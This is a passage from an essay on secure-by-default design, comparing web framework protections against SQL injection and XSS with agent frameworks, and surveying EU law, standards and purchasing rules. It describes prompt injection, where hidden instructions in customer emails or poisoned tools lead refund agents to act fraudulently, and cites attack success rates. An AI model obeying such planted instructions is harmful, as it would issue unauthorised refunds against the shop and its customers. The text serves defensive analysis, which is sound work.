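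This affects how much a new default can achieve. In the earlier invented example, turning on framework B's control by default raised coverage by 24 points, with 15% of developers having already opted in and 5% later opting out. A control as demanding as a strong CSP might have an opt-in rate of only 5%. But if it broke so many agents that half of B's developers switched it off, the gain would be 0.30 × (1 − 0.50 − 0.05), or 13.5 points.

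Counting agents with an approval step could be as misleading as counting sites with a CSP, because the total would include agents whose developers copied the step from OpenAI's sample code, which approves every call.

Google's solution would be hard to copy for agents. A nonce works because the framework can mark the site's own scripts and the browser can reject any others, including the attacker's. In a prompt injection, the attacker uses the shop's own refund tool. Marking the tool as trusted doesn't help, because the same tool issues both honest and fraudulent refunds. Something has to check the details of each call, such as the amount and the customer, against the shop's rules, which the framework's maintainers don't have.

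Framework maintainers also have less control over a rollout than Chrome's developers did. They could turn the cookie rule on for a small share of users, watch for problems and turn it off again. An agent framework is part of each developer's program, so a new default has no effect until the developer installs the new version. If the default breaks something, the maintainers can't quickly reverse it for everyone.

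## Database queries and page templates: protections built into web frameworks

Few sites have a strong CSP, but many get other protections by default from modern web frameworks, which build database queries and pages in ways that stop untrusted input from running as code. Google took this approach furthest, and for more than a decade nobody has reported a SQL injection flaw in the applications that use its safe database libraries.

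Agent frameworks can't copy the method directly, because a language model reads instructions and data in one stream of text. But experience with web frameworks helps show which protections developers use and which they forget.

### An order number that changes a query

SQL is the language most programs use to query a database. Suppose customers can look up an order on the shop's website by typing its number. The site's code might build the query by joining two pieces of text:

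```python
db.execute("SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE number = " + typed)
```

If a customer types `1042`, the database returns order 1042. If the customer types `1042 OR 1=1`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE number = 1042 OR 1=1
```

Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition, and the page lists them all. This is SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as an instruction instead of treating it all as a value.

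A parameter prevents this by keeping the value out of the query's text:

```python
db.execute("SELECT item, status FROM orders WHERE number = ?", [typed])
```

The database works out the query's structure with the question mark standing in for the value, so the value can't change that structure. If the value is `1042 OR 1=1`, the database treats all of it as an order number, and the `OR` can't add a condition.

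Developers can still forget to use parameters. An object-relational mapper (ORM) takes that decision away from them by letting them treat database rows as ordinary objects. In Django, the lookup is:

```python
Order.objects.filter(number=typed)
```

Django writes the SQL and passes the order number as a parameter, so the developer doesn't need to know that SQL injection exists. The safe version is also the shortest of the three, which probably makes developers more likely to use it.

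Parameters can stand only for values, not column names. If the shop lets customers sort their orders by date or price, the column name has to go into the query itself. The safe solution is to pick the name from a fixed list, but a developer in a hurry may paste in whatever the browser sends.

### Templates that escape text

A template is a web page with gaps for the program to fill, as in `<p>{{ review }}</p>`. If an attacker submits a review containing a script, Django escapes it by replacing each `<` with `&lt;`, which browsers display as a `<` sign instead of reading as the start of a tag. Visitors see the script as text, and it doesn't run.

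Before Ruby on Rails 3, developers had to add the letter `h` to escape each value, as in `<%=h review %>`. A page without the `h` looked fine in testing because ordinary reviews don't contain scripts. The major frameworks made escaping automatic at different times.

| Framework | Escaping on by default since | How to turn it off for one value |
|---|---|---|
| Django | Version 1.0, 2008 | `safe` |
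| Ruby on Rails | Version 3.0, 2010 | `raw` |
| React | First public release, 2013 | `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` |
| Angular | Version 2, 2016 | `bypassSecurityTrustHtml` |

Angular's predecessor, AngularJS, had a similar default from 2013. In plain PHP, `echo $review` still prints the review unescaped, so the developer has to call `htmlspecialchars` each time. PHP teams could get automatic escaping by adding a template library such as Twig. So for years, a site's protection depended on its language and framework, much as an agent's may now.

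An invented example shows why the default matters so much. Suppose a site prints customers' text in 40 places and a developer forgets to escape it 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose the framework escapes text automatically, and the developer turns this off only in two places that need formatted text. With the same 5% error rate in those two places, the chance of getting both right is 0.95², or about 90%.

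### Nine versions of one website

In their 2011 paper *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner tested whether built-in protection and programming language affect security. They used nine versions of the same website from a 2007 programming contest. Professional teams of three had 30 hours to build a small community site where members take a personality test and look for people to contact. Three teams used Java, three PHP and three Perl. Finifter read all the code, and the researchers ran an automated attack tool on each site.

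| Language | Flaws in each team's site | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 4, 5, 8 | 17 |
| PHP | 10, 10, 12 | 32 |
| Perl | 4, 5, 33 | 42 |

Programming language made no clear difference overall. The Perl site with 33 flaws had no protection against XSS, but the other two Perl sites did as well as the Java ones.

Finifter and Wagner report a significant difference between Java and PHP (p = 0.033). They say they corrected for comparing three pairs of languages, but their counts give 0.033 without the correction and about 0.10 with it, so chance is still a reasonable explanation. The teams also chose their own languages, so any real difference might come from the programmers.

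Framework support mattered more for some flaws than for others. In the study's terms, a developer switches on an "opt-in" protection once for the whole application, but has to call a "manual" one wherever it is needed.

| Protection | Framework support | Sites | Secure sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping login sessions safe | Opt-in or opt-out | 7 | 7 |
| | None | 2 | 0 |
| Rejecting forged requests from other sites | Always on | 1 | 1 |
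| | Manual | 1 | 1 |
| | None | 7 | 0 |
| Storing passwords safely | Opt-out | 1 | 1 |
| | Opt-in | 4 | 0 |
| | None | 4 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that automatic protection works and manual protection has little value. Their best evidence for automatic protection comes from login sessions, because one of the two sites that were secure against forged requests relied on a manual protection.

Three of the seven teams with session support had to opt in, and all three did, but none of the teams with opt-in password storage used it. (The paper's table lists four such teams, but its text says that no PHP framework offered automatic password storage, which would leave two.) Teams probably opted in to session support because a site needs sessions to keep people logged in and the framework's version is the easiest to use. A site that stores passwords as plain text, however, works just as well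 as a secure one until someone steals the database. Agent developers may likewise be quicker to switch on tracing, which helps them directly, than approval steps.

Manual protection also failed when developers knew about it. In 30 of the 91 cases, the team had used the right protection elsewhere on the same site but had missed one place. OpenAI's approval steps are also manual, because the developer marks each tool separately. A developer who marks the refund tool could still forget the one that cancels orders.

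The study can't show whether ORMs prevent SQL injection or whether automatic escaping prevents XSS. The nine sites had only four SQL injection flaws in total, and the contest took place before the major frameworks made escaping automatic. The researchers also tested 19 hypotheses and warn that one or two of their three significant results could be due to chance.

### Twenty students and a password database

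Password storage is a good test of opt-in protection because most programmers have heard that they should do it safely. The site should store a hash, which is a scrambled version of the password that is hard to reverse. It should also add a random value (a salt) to each password before hashing, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. Ten used Spring, a Java framework with a ready-made class for hashing passwords, and ten used JavaServer Faces (JSF), a Java framework without one. The researchers told half of each group to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy the frameworks were to use.

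| | Spring, with a hashing class | JSF, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 3 of 5 did | 1 of 5 did |
| Not told | 0 of 5 did | 0 of 5 did |

All three students who succeeded with Spring used its hashing class. But the class made no difference to the students who had no security instruction, because none of them looked for it.

The comparison between Spring and JSF is too small to support a conclusion. One JSF student missed the researchers' standard by half a point because their code repeated the hash 1,000 times instead of 10,000. The effect of the instruction is clearer. Seven of the ten students who received it hashed the passwords in some way, and none of the others did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about three studies out of a thousand.

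Knowing about password storage didn't guarantee that students stored passwords securely. One student who claimed the highest level of knowledge saved them as plain text. The student with the lowest security expertise, who got the instruction and used Spring, hashed them correctly, although the registration code didn't work in the end. In a pilot, some students added secure storage only after a questionnaire mentioned it, so they had the skill but hadn't thought to use it.

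These were students working on an imaginary site, and some might have been more careful with real passwords. But the professional teams in the contest ignored opt-in password storage too. If developers treat approval steps the same way, most agents built by people who aren't thinking about security will lack them. The result also suggests an easy partial remedy, which is for managers to ask for approval steps when they order an agent. That request may have more effect than the framework does.

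Naiakshina and colleagues found no framework with opt-out password storage, probably because a framework can't easily tell a password from other text. Finifter and Wagner, however, list one for Perl, and the team that used it was one of only two that stored passwords safely. This fits the thesis about defaults, though it is a single case.

### Queries that won't compile

An ORM makes it easy to query a database safely, but it usually leaves the unsafe method available. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google removed the unsafe method from most of its code.

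Ordinary database libraries accept a query as plain text, so they have no way to distinguish a query written entirely by a developer from one that includes text a customer typed. Google's library instead accepts only a type called `TrustedSqlString`, which developers can build only from text in the program's source code. A program that joins an order number typed by a customer to the query won't compile, so the developer has to pass the number as a parameter.

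Some programs need unusual queries, so there is an escape hatch, a documented way to bypass a protection in a single place. Google's build tools reject direct use of the ordinary database functions unless the module is on a central list. Security experts manage the list and review each module before adding it. With an ordinary escape hatch, the developer who wants to use it makes this decision, possibly under deadline pressure.

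Hundreds of applications use these libraries, and Kern says none has had a reported SQL injection flaw in over a decade. Kern works at Google, and some flaws may have gone unreported, but Google pays outside researchers for reports, so many people have had a reason to look for them. Google Photos, whose developers used Google's hardened frameworks from the start, has also never had a reported XSS flaw.

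A small team maintains the libraries that thousands of developers use. Similarly, the maintainers of a public framework write its code once for everyone who uses it.

The method assumes that developers mean well. A developer determined to get around it could build a `TrustedSqlString` from a customer's text by looking up each character in a list written in the source code. Kern says this isn't a significant problem at Google because the code would look obviously wrong.

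How well the method works also depends on the language. Go prevents other code from changing a type's private fields through reflection, a feature for inspecting a program as it runs. Java has ways around such restrictions, and in some dynamic languages a field is private mainly by convention. A framework for Python agents could copy the design, but the guarantee would be weaker than in Go.

### Escape hatches and old code

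Once a framework makes the safe method the default, the remaining flaws should be mostly in code that doesn't use it. In Django, a developer can send the database a hand-written query with `Order.objects.raw()`. This is safe if a customer's text is passed as a parameter, but joining the text to the query makes SQL injection possible again. React's property for inserting raw HTML is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a name that at least warns the developer and makes risky code easy for a reviewer to find.

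Other programs never adopted a framework with these defaults. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-129180* (2026) describes an injection flaw from November in a visitor management system. The flaw involves `mysqli_query`, a PHP function that sends query text straight to the database. The same PHP extension has supported parameters for about 20 years, but developers must choose to use them.

Escaping can also be wrong for the place where the text ends up. Replacing `<` protects ordinary page text, but it isn't enough when the server puts a customer's text inside one of the page's own scripts. Finifter and Wagner found no framework that handled this case in any of the three languages, and one of the Java sites had three flaws as a result.

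However, software can become safer even if most of its old code stays in place. In about 2019, Android's developers began to favor languages that prevent memory errors, another common type of flaw, for new code. According to Kern, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most existing code was still in C and C++. This suggests that agent frameworks could get much of the benefit of a safer default by applying it only to new projects.

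### Why SQL injection still ranks second

These defaults have been around for more than a decade, yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* puts XSS first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws for good* notes that experts already considered such flaws "unforgivable" in 2007.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, bases its ranking on CVE records, which are entries in a public catalog of reported flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition used 39,080 records. XSS records increased by more than 3,000 in a year, and SQL injection records by almost 1,000.

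These are counts of reports, not rates. In an invented example, 2% of 100,000 programs have a SQL injection flaw. Ten years later, 1% of 300,000 programs have one. The risk per program has halved, but the number of flawed programs has risen from 2,000 to 3,000.

Counts can also rise because people look harder for flaws or label them more consistently. The share of records whose publisher named the type of flaw rose from 53% to 67% in a year. The catalog mostly covers software that other people install, so it counts a flaw in a popular plug-in once, however many sites use it, and probably omits flaws in the shop's own code.

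Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, however, SQL injection isn't in the top ten types, and XSS is only tenth (MITRE, 2025). One possible reason is that scanning tools find some types of flaw easily, so researchers report many that nobody attacks. Attackers still exploit old kinds of mistakes, though. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of entries in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws belong to types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

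OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) comes closer to measuring a rate. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, asked testing companies what share of applications had each flaw at least once, and received data on more than 2.8 million applications. It combined those shares with scores for how easy each flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does. Injection, a category that includes both SQL injection and XSS, fell from third place in the 2021 ranking to fifth.

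The fall could mean that injection became less common, or only that other risks grew. The applications also aren't a random sample. But OWASP describes SQL injection as infrequent and XSS as frequent, which suggests that parameterized queries and ORMs have worked better than escaping. It also says that standardized frameworks seem to be reducing failures in login systems.

Good data on vulnerability rates by language is hard to find. Dark Reading reported some old figures from the security company WhiteHat. Nearly 40% of sites built with ColdFusion had SQL injection flaws, compared with 14 to 15% of those built with the Java technologies Struts and JSP. Half of the .NET sites had XSS flaws, the lowest rate of any platform.

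These gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of programming language. Many sites used several technologies, and a bank that chose Java probably had a bigger security budget than a small shop that chose ColdFusion. Naiakshina and colleagues cite another study in which PHP applications had more flaws, but so did applications written by freelancers. Together with the nine contest sites, these findings are weak evidence that language affected web security and somewhat better evidence that particular built-in protections did.

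### A prompt has no placeholder

The shop's agent receives its instructions and a customer's email in a single prompt, just as the unsafe query combined the shop's SQL with the customer's text. Prompts have no equivalent of query parameters, which would be the obvious remedy.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameter can keep them separate whatever the customer types. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can put tags around the email, and training can teach the model to ignore orders inside them, but both only make an attack less likely to work. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

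The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Sending the same typed text to a parameterized query 500 times achieves nothing. In the study of poisoned tools, however, 0.4% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who sent 500 emails would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks may work repeatedly and others never.

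Developers can restore some of the separation outside the model. David C recommends fixed safeguards that limit what a system can do, and points to work on such designs by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. In one kind of design, one model plans the steps without seeing the email. A second model reads the email but has no tools, and returns only an order number. A hidden instruction could still make the second model return the wrong number, but couldn't add a step to the plan. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can't change its plan in response to the email.

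### Permissions for an agent that reads strangers' text

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider doesn't have. The remedy is to give the program only the powers it needs, a rule called least privilege. One version of this rule, from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more power than that person.

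For a customer who is logged in to the shop's website, the application could create a refund tool that works only on that customer's orders:

```python
def refund_tool_for(customer):
    def refund(order_number):
        order = find_order(order_number, owner=customer)
        return issue_refund(order.number, order.price)
    return refund
```

The application supplies the customer and looks up the price, so the model can choose only the order number. This is the agent's closest equivalent to a parameterized query. A hidden instruction can't make the agent refund another customer's order or raise the amount. It could still make the agent request refunds for all of this customer's orders, so the shop also needs the daily limit in `issue_refund`.

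Web frameworks never automated the check that a user is allowed to see the data they request. Even with a parameterized query, a customer who types someone else's order number will see that person's order unless the developer has added a check for ownership. Finifter and Wagner found no framework that prevented such mistakes automatically, because the right check depends on each application's rules. OWASP now ranks broken access control as the most serious risk to web applications, and MITRE moved missing authorization from ninth to fourth in a year in its ranking of software weaknesses.

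Agents therefore lack the web's best default and depend on a type of check that web developers still often get wrong. Framework maintainers could at least make these checks harder to forget. For example, a framework could block a tool that changes data from loading until the developer states whose permissions the tool uses. Like `TrustedSqlString`, this would catch an omission before the program ran and wouldn't interrupt anyone afterwards.

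Approval steps can also carry over, because they check an action whatever led the model to request it. A careful manager can refuse a suspicious refund whether the request came from a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake. But approval is much less reliable than a query parameter, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

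## Laws, standards and purchasing rules that could change defaults

Framework maintainers have so far been largely free to choose defaults. From December 11, 2027, the EU will require companies that supply software commercially in its market to ship it with a secure configuration, and the rule will probably cover some agent frameworks. It won't cover free frameworks that earn their makers nothing, or an agent that an online shop builds and runs for itself. Purchasing rules can apply more widely, because a buyer can ask any supplier for a particular default.

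### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including components supplied separately. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and, where the assessment shows that this requirement is relevant, supply the product "with a secure by default configuration". The manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

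The act doesn't define a secure configuration or mention approval steps. Manufacturers have to work out what is secure from the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use. Suppose a company sells shops a downloadable agent that can issue refunds. The company can easily foresee that some customer emails will contain hidden instructions, so its risk assessment has to address them. If the agent issues refunds without approval by default, the company needs to show that something else, such as a spending limit, makes the default safe enough.

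According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, manufacturers may not judge risks by cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk. A manufacturer therefore can't simply argue that approvals would put off new customers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Technical standards will determine much of what "secure by default" means in practice. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has recognized for this purpose, authorities presume that the product complies. But Fermigier (2026) reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* that no such standards existed in mid-September 2026. A standard might require an approval step for tools that move money, or it might accept a clear explanation of how to turn that step on. Until the standards exist, it is hard to know whether a commercial framework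 with opt-in approvals would comply.

The CRA also requires stricter assessment of products it lists as "important" or "critical". Agent frameworks aren't on either list, but certain container systems are. The sandbox around an agent may therefore be assessed more strictly than the framework that leaves the sandbox off.

### Reporting now, secure defaults in 2027

One part of the CRA already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

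- an early warning within 24 hours of finding out
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification

This duty covers products that were on the market before it began. If attackers use DNS rebinding against a commercial desktop agent built with an old MCP library, the company that sells the agent has to report the attack and tell its users how to protect themselves. The duty doesn't require the company to change the default, but the reports could give authorities much better information about which insecure defaults attackers exploit.

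It is less clear whether a missing approval step counts as a vulnerability. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include one. The US vulnerability database has also listed an insecure default in the TypeScript MCP library. But several framework maintainers consider it someone else's job to check tools, and a company that takes the same view might not report an attack that an approval step would have stopped.

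The secure-by-default rule starts on December 11, 2027, a date the European Commission repeated in July in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026). Products on the market by then are exempt until someone makes a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature that increases the security risk. Agent frameworks change so often that few will stay exempt for long.

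Some old defaults could survive anyway. According to Orrick, modifying a product released before the deadline doesn't oblige its maker to make the whole product comply. A company that adds a browser tool to its framework in 2028 may have to secure that tool but could leave an old approval setting unchanged.

Calling a framework unfinished won't help companies much either. The act lets them release test versions that don't comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible warning. OpenAI's Python SDK has been available for about 20 months, so a version number below 1.0 probably wouldn't be enough to qualify it as a test version.

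### Three suppliers under the CRA

The CRA has a separate category, with lighter duties, for open-source software stewards. These organizations give lasting support to free software that others use commercially, but don't sell it themselves. This table shows how the rules would probably apply to three kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | Likely role | Secure defaults required? | Reports of exploited flaws required? |
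|---|---|---|---|
| A company selling a hosted agent platform, with nothing to download | None | No | No |
| The same company, if it adds a desktop app that needs the platform | Manufacturer | From December 2027 | Since September 2026 |
| A vendor giving away an SDK that sells its paid services | Manufacturer | From December 2027 | Since September 2026 |
| A vendor giving away an SDK that it doesn't make money from | Steward | No | From December 2027, if it helps develop the SDK |
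| A foundation hosting MCP | Steward | No | From December 2027, if it helps develop the SDKs |

Orrick reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely without the customer installing anything. Another EU law, NIS 2, requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage their security risks. But according to the CRA, NIS 2 doesn't directly set security requirements for products. A hosted agent platform like OpenAI's Agents API could therefore keep its sandbox optional.

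But if customers install an app that can't do its job without the platform, the CRA treats the platform's share of the work as part of the product. Two companies could offer the same refund agent, and only the one with an app would have to give it secure defaults.

Whether a vendor that publishes a free SDK counts as its manufacturer or only its steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act depends on how the vendor makes its money. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives an example of each. A company that publishes a free JavaScript library and also uses it in a product it sells is only the library's steward, while a company that publishes a free VPN app through which users can pay for extra servers is a manufacturer.

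OpenAI's Agents SDK looks more like the VPN, since developers who use it will often pay OpenAI for model calls. OpenAI could argue that developers can also use the SDK with other companies' models, which makes it more like the library. LangChain is harder to classify, because its framework is free and its logging product, LangSmith, is sold separately and optional. Under the draft guidance, selling optional support services doesn't count as making money from the software, but selling other services through it does.

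The final guidance from July keeps this basic distinction, according to Orrick. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

To qualify for the lighter rules for open-source software, a vendor must publish its source code under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. A vendor that gives away a closed SDK as part of its business has the same obligations as any other manufacturer.

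Some companies offer both a paid edition and a nearly identical free one. They count as manufacturers of the paid edition and stewards of the free one, so the law requires secure defaults only in the paid edition. A company would probably rather keep one set of defaults than two, and free users would then get secure defaults too.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. One of the European Commission's draft examples describes a very similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit publishes a free SDK, its members pay fees, and companies lend it developers. In that example, the nonprofit is a steward, and its members aren't responsible for the SDK's compliance.

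A steward has to write a security policy and cooperate with authorities that ask for help. What it must report depends on what it does for the project. A steward that only handles branding and events doesn't have to report anything. If it runs the servers on which developers build the software, it must report severe incidents on those servers, and if it also supplies engineers, it must report exploited vulnerabilities as well. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking any of these rules.

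ENISA's factsheet lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving them a separate start date. But the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives December 11, 2027 as the start date for stewards' duties. That matches the act, because the article that creates stewards' reporting duties doesn't apply until then.

None of this would have made the Rust MCP library protect its users as early as the TypeScript one did. The CRA lets a foundation decide whether its security policy will require every official library to have the same protections on by default. A foundation that required this could use MCP's conformance tests to check.

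### Free frameworks inside paid products

The CRA can still affect a free framework through the companies that build on it. If the company selling the refund agent used LangChain, it isn't responsible for whether LangChain complies, but its own product has to be secure by default. If refunds need an approval step, the company has to turn on the one in LangChain before it ships the agent.

The company must also check that the framework doesn't make its product less secure. It could look at the framework's history of security updates, search vulnerability databases or run its own tests. If it finds a vulnerability, it has to tell the maintainers, and if it writes a fix, it has to share the code. Over time, these reports and fixes could give maintainers the evidence and code for a safer default.

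The Commission can make such checks easier by setting up voluntary schemes that certify the security of open-source software. Companies and public bodies that use a framework could pay for its certificate, so volunteers wouldn't have to. Fermigier reports that no scheme exists yet. A future scheme could test a framework's defaults as well as its code, and companies could see which frameworks passed before choosing one.

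The CRA's largest gap is agents that organizations build for their own use. The shop doesn't supply its refund agent to anyone, so the agent isn't on the market and the CRA doesn't apply to it. If about half of all agents are custom-built, as Anthropic's survey roughly suggests, and most of those stay in-house, the CRA leaves out a large share of the agents that framework defaults could protect. It will probably mainly affect ready-made agents that people install, such as coding agents.

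### The AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to regulating how organizations use agents. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets public benefits, like the one Hossain and colleagues attacked with a false note. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

Article 25 of the act requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its tools or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A supplier that publishes its tool under a free and open-source license doesn't need such an agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. So a benefits agency's contractor could demand documentation from a commercial framework vendor but not from the maintainers of an open-source framework. The commercial vendor would have to explain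 its defaults but wouldn't have to change them.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like the benefits agent.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable to compensate people for damage from an unsafe product even if it wasn't at fault. The European Union therefore describes the directive as complementary to the CRA. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it covers hosted agents that the CRA leaves out.

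If an agent that organizes family photos deletes someone's collection because its maker left approvals off, the owner could claim for the lost data under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. An online shop couldn't claim for fraudulent refunds, because the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. The directive also excludes free software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds a free agent framework into its own product can be liable for harm the product causes. This gives the company a reason to check the framework's defaults, but only if it expects customers to sue.

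### Pledges, guidance and lists of risks

Outside the EU, the main measures are voluntary for framework makers.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Date | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure by Design pledge, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Companies that sign it, for their business software | May 2024 | Login protections and default passwords |
| Proposed security controls for AI, from the US standards agency NIST | Organizations that run AI systems, including agents | August 2025 | Permissions and logging |
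| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from OWASP | Teams that build or secure agents | December 2025 | Limits on tools and credentials |
| Governance framework for agentic AI, from Singapore | Organizations that deploy agents | January 2026 | Approval steps and limits on tools |

The CISA pledge is the only one of the four that asks software makers to commit to changing their own products. Signatories promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as getting more customers to use multifactor authentication. That kind of target is sensible because it concerns how widely a feature is used, not just whether it exists. But the pledge doesn't mention agents, and its effect is hard to separate from what companies were doing anyway. Microsoft, one of the first to sign, had turned on multifactor authentication for new business customers in 2019, five years before the pledge.

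An agent version of the pledge could ask framework makers to publish the share of tools that run without approval, where they have the data. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably measure this for some of their customers, but the maintainer of a free library that collects no usage data could not.

NIST's proposal adapts its existing catalog of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. US agencies already use that catalog, so they might apply the new controls to their agents without a new law. In February 2026, NIST began a wider effort on standards for agents. A standard would do more to change defaults if it named a specific one that buyers could ask for, since framework makers could keep their current defaults under a general recommendation to limit permissions.

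Singapore's guidance and OWASP's list are useful to teams that already want to secure their agents, but they have little influence on developers who never read them, for whom defaults matter most. The 2026 US executive order covers access to models, so it doesn't affect framework defaults.

### Purchasing rules and insurance

Public and private buyers can set their own security requirements without waiting for new legislation. Under the CRA, EU countries can't add security requirements for putting a product on the market, but they can add them for products that public bodies buy or use. When a public body buys a product that the CRA covers, its country must make sure that the purchase takes the act's security requirements into account.

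A city buying an agent to handle parking fines could put one sentence in the contract: "In a new installation, the agent must not issue a refund until someone has approved it or written a rule that allows it." The city can test this in a few minutes, and can require the same of a hosted platform, which the CRA generally does not cover, or of a contractor that uses a free framework.

Other customers may or may not benefit. A vendor might change its default for everyone, because maintaining one version is cheaper, or it might create a special setting for government customers. Anthropic's auto mode already has different defaults for different customers. A buyer who wants to help others could ask the vendor to make the safer setting its general default, though few buyers have a reason to pay for that.

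Small shops usually can't negotiate contracts with software companies, but they may have insurance. Cyber insurers already ask many customers whether they use multifactor authentication, and they could also ask about agents' approval steps and refund limits. An insurer can consider the agent as it runs, including controls outside the framework, whichever vendor or language the shop chose. But the answers are hard to check, because a shop whose code approves every request automatically could still truthfully report having an "approval step". Insurers also have few past claims to help them work out how much a given control should lower the premium.

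### Objections to mandatory defaults

Open-source developers' main worry about the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) was that the burden would fall on volunteers, and many are still unprepared. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* that OpenSSF found 66% of people working in open source were neither aware of the deadline nor ready for it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to people who only contribute code to someone else's project, or to an individual who publishes a free library and collects donations. Package indexes such as PyPI don't take on duties just by hosting software. The best-known agent frameworks come from companies, several of them very large, so a rule about the frameworks' defaults would rarely bind a volunteer.

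The law still burdens open-source maintainers indirectly. OpenSSF expects manufacturers to contact open-source projects for help when they trace an exploited vulnerability to a project's code. If 200 companies use the same MCP library, its maintainers could get 200 emails in the same 24 hours. The law makes the manufacturers responsible, but a conscientious maintainer will probably still try to answer. Companies that depend on a library could reduce this burden by paying for its maintenance.

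Companies would treat the rules as a checklist. Most websites that had a Content Security Policy got little protection from it. A framework maker could likewise add an approval step that is turned on but easy to satisfy without asking anyone.

Testing how a framework behaves is better than checking that a feature exists. An assessor could install the framework, add a refund tool by following the first example in the documentation, send an email with a hidden instruction and see whether any money moves. The CRA requires manufacturers to test their products regularly, and Orrick reports that repeating the same test isn't enough. Manufacturers have to consider whether new threats call for new tests. A company could still design its framework to pass the known tests, but that takes more effort than filling in a form.

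If the law required an approval step for every tool call, many users would switch it off, as Claude Code's users have shown. A regulator that ignored this could raise the number of frameworks with an approval step while barely changing the number of agents that run with one.

This is a good argument for being selective. Checks that interrupt nobody, such as the Origin check in MCP libraries, are easy to require because developers have little reason to remove them. Approval steps make more sense when limited to a few risky tools. The CRA already lets users turn off automatic updates and activity logs, which must otherwise be on where they apply. Most of Microsoft's new business customers kept multifactor authentication when it was the default, so a default can still be useful when users are able to turn it off.

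**Standards would freeze a young technology.** A detailed standard for MCP written in 2025 might have required certain checks during the opening handshake, which the protocol dropped in 2026. Companies would then have had to choose between complying with the standard and using the current protocol.

The CRA avoids this by stating goals and leaving the technology open, but that makes it vague. A standard could be more specific and still leave the technology open by specifying what must not happen, for example that a newly installed agent must not spend money without permission. Developers could meet that requirement with an approval step, a spending limit or something that doesn't exist yet. The Commission doesn't have to review the CRA until December 2030, so requirements that will need frequent changes belong in the standards.

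### Framework makers or deployers?

A rule for framework makers would be easier to enforce because there are few of them. Five frameworks account for about 90% of Python downloads in the corrected figures. If downloads roughly match deployments, and a third of custom-built agents use a framework, a rule binding those five makers would affect about 30% of custom-built agents. At the hypothetical opt-in and opt-out rates from the earlier example, turning a control on by default would raise coverage by 24 percentage points.

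A rule for deployers could reach every agent, including those built without a framework. Suppose 15% of all custom-built agents already have the control. If a fraction *c* of the other deployers obey the rule, coverage rises by 85 × *c* points. This rule does better than one for frameworks once more than about 28% of those deployers comply. Banks and hospitals should reach that rate easily because they have regulators and security staff. Small companies that have never heard of the rule may not, and an authority would have to check thousands of organizations to measure compliance.

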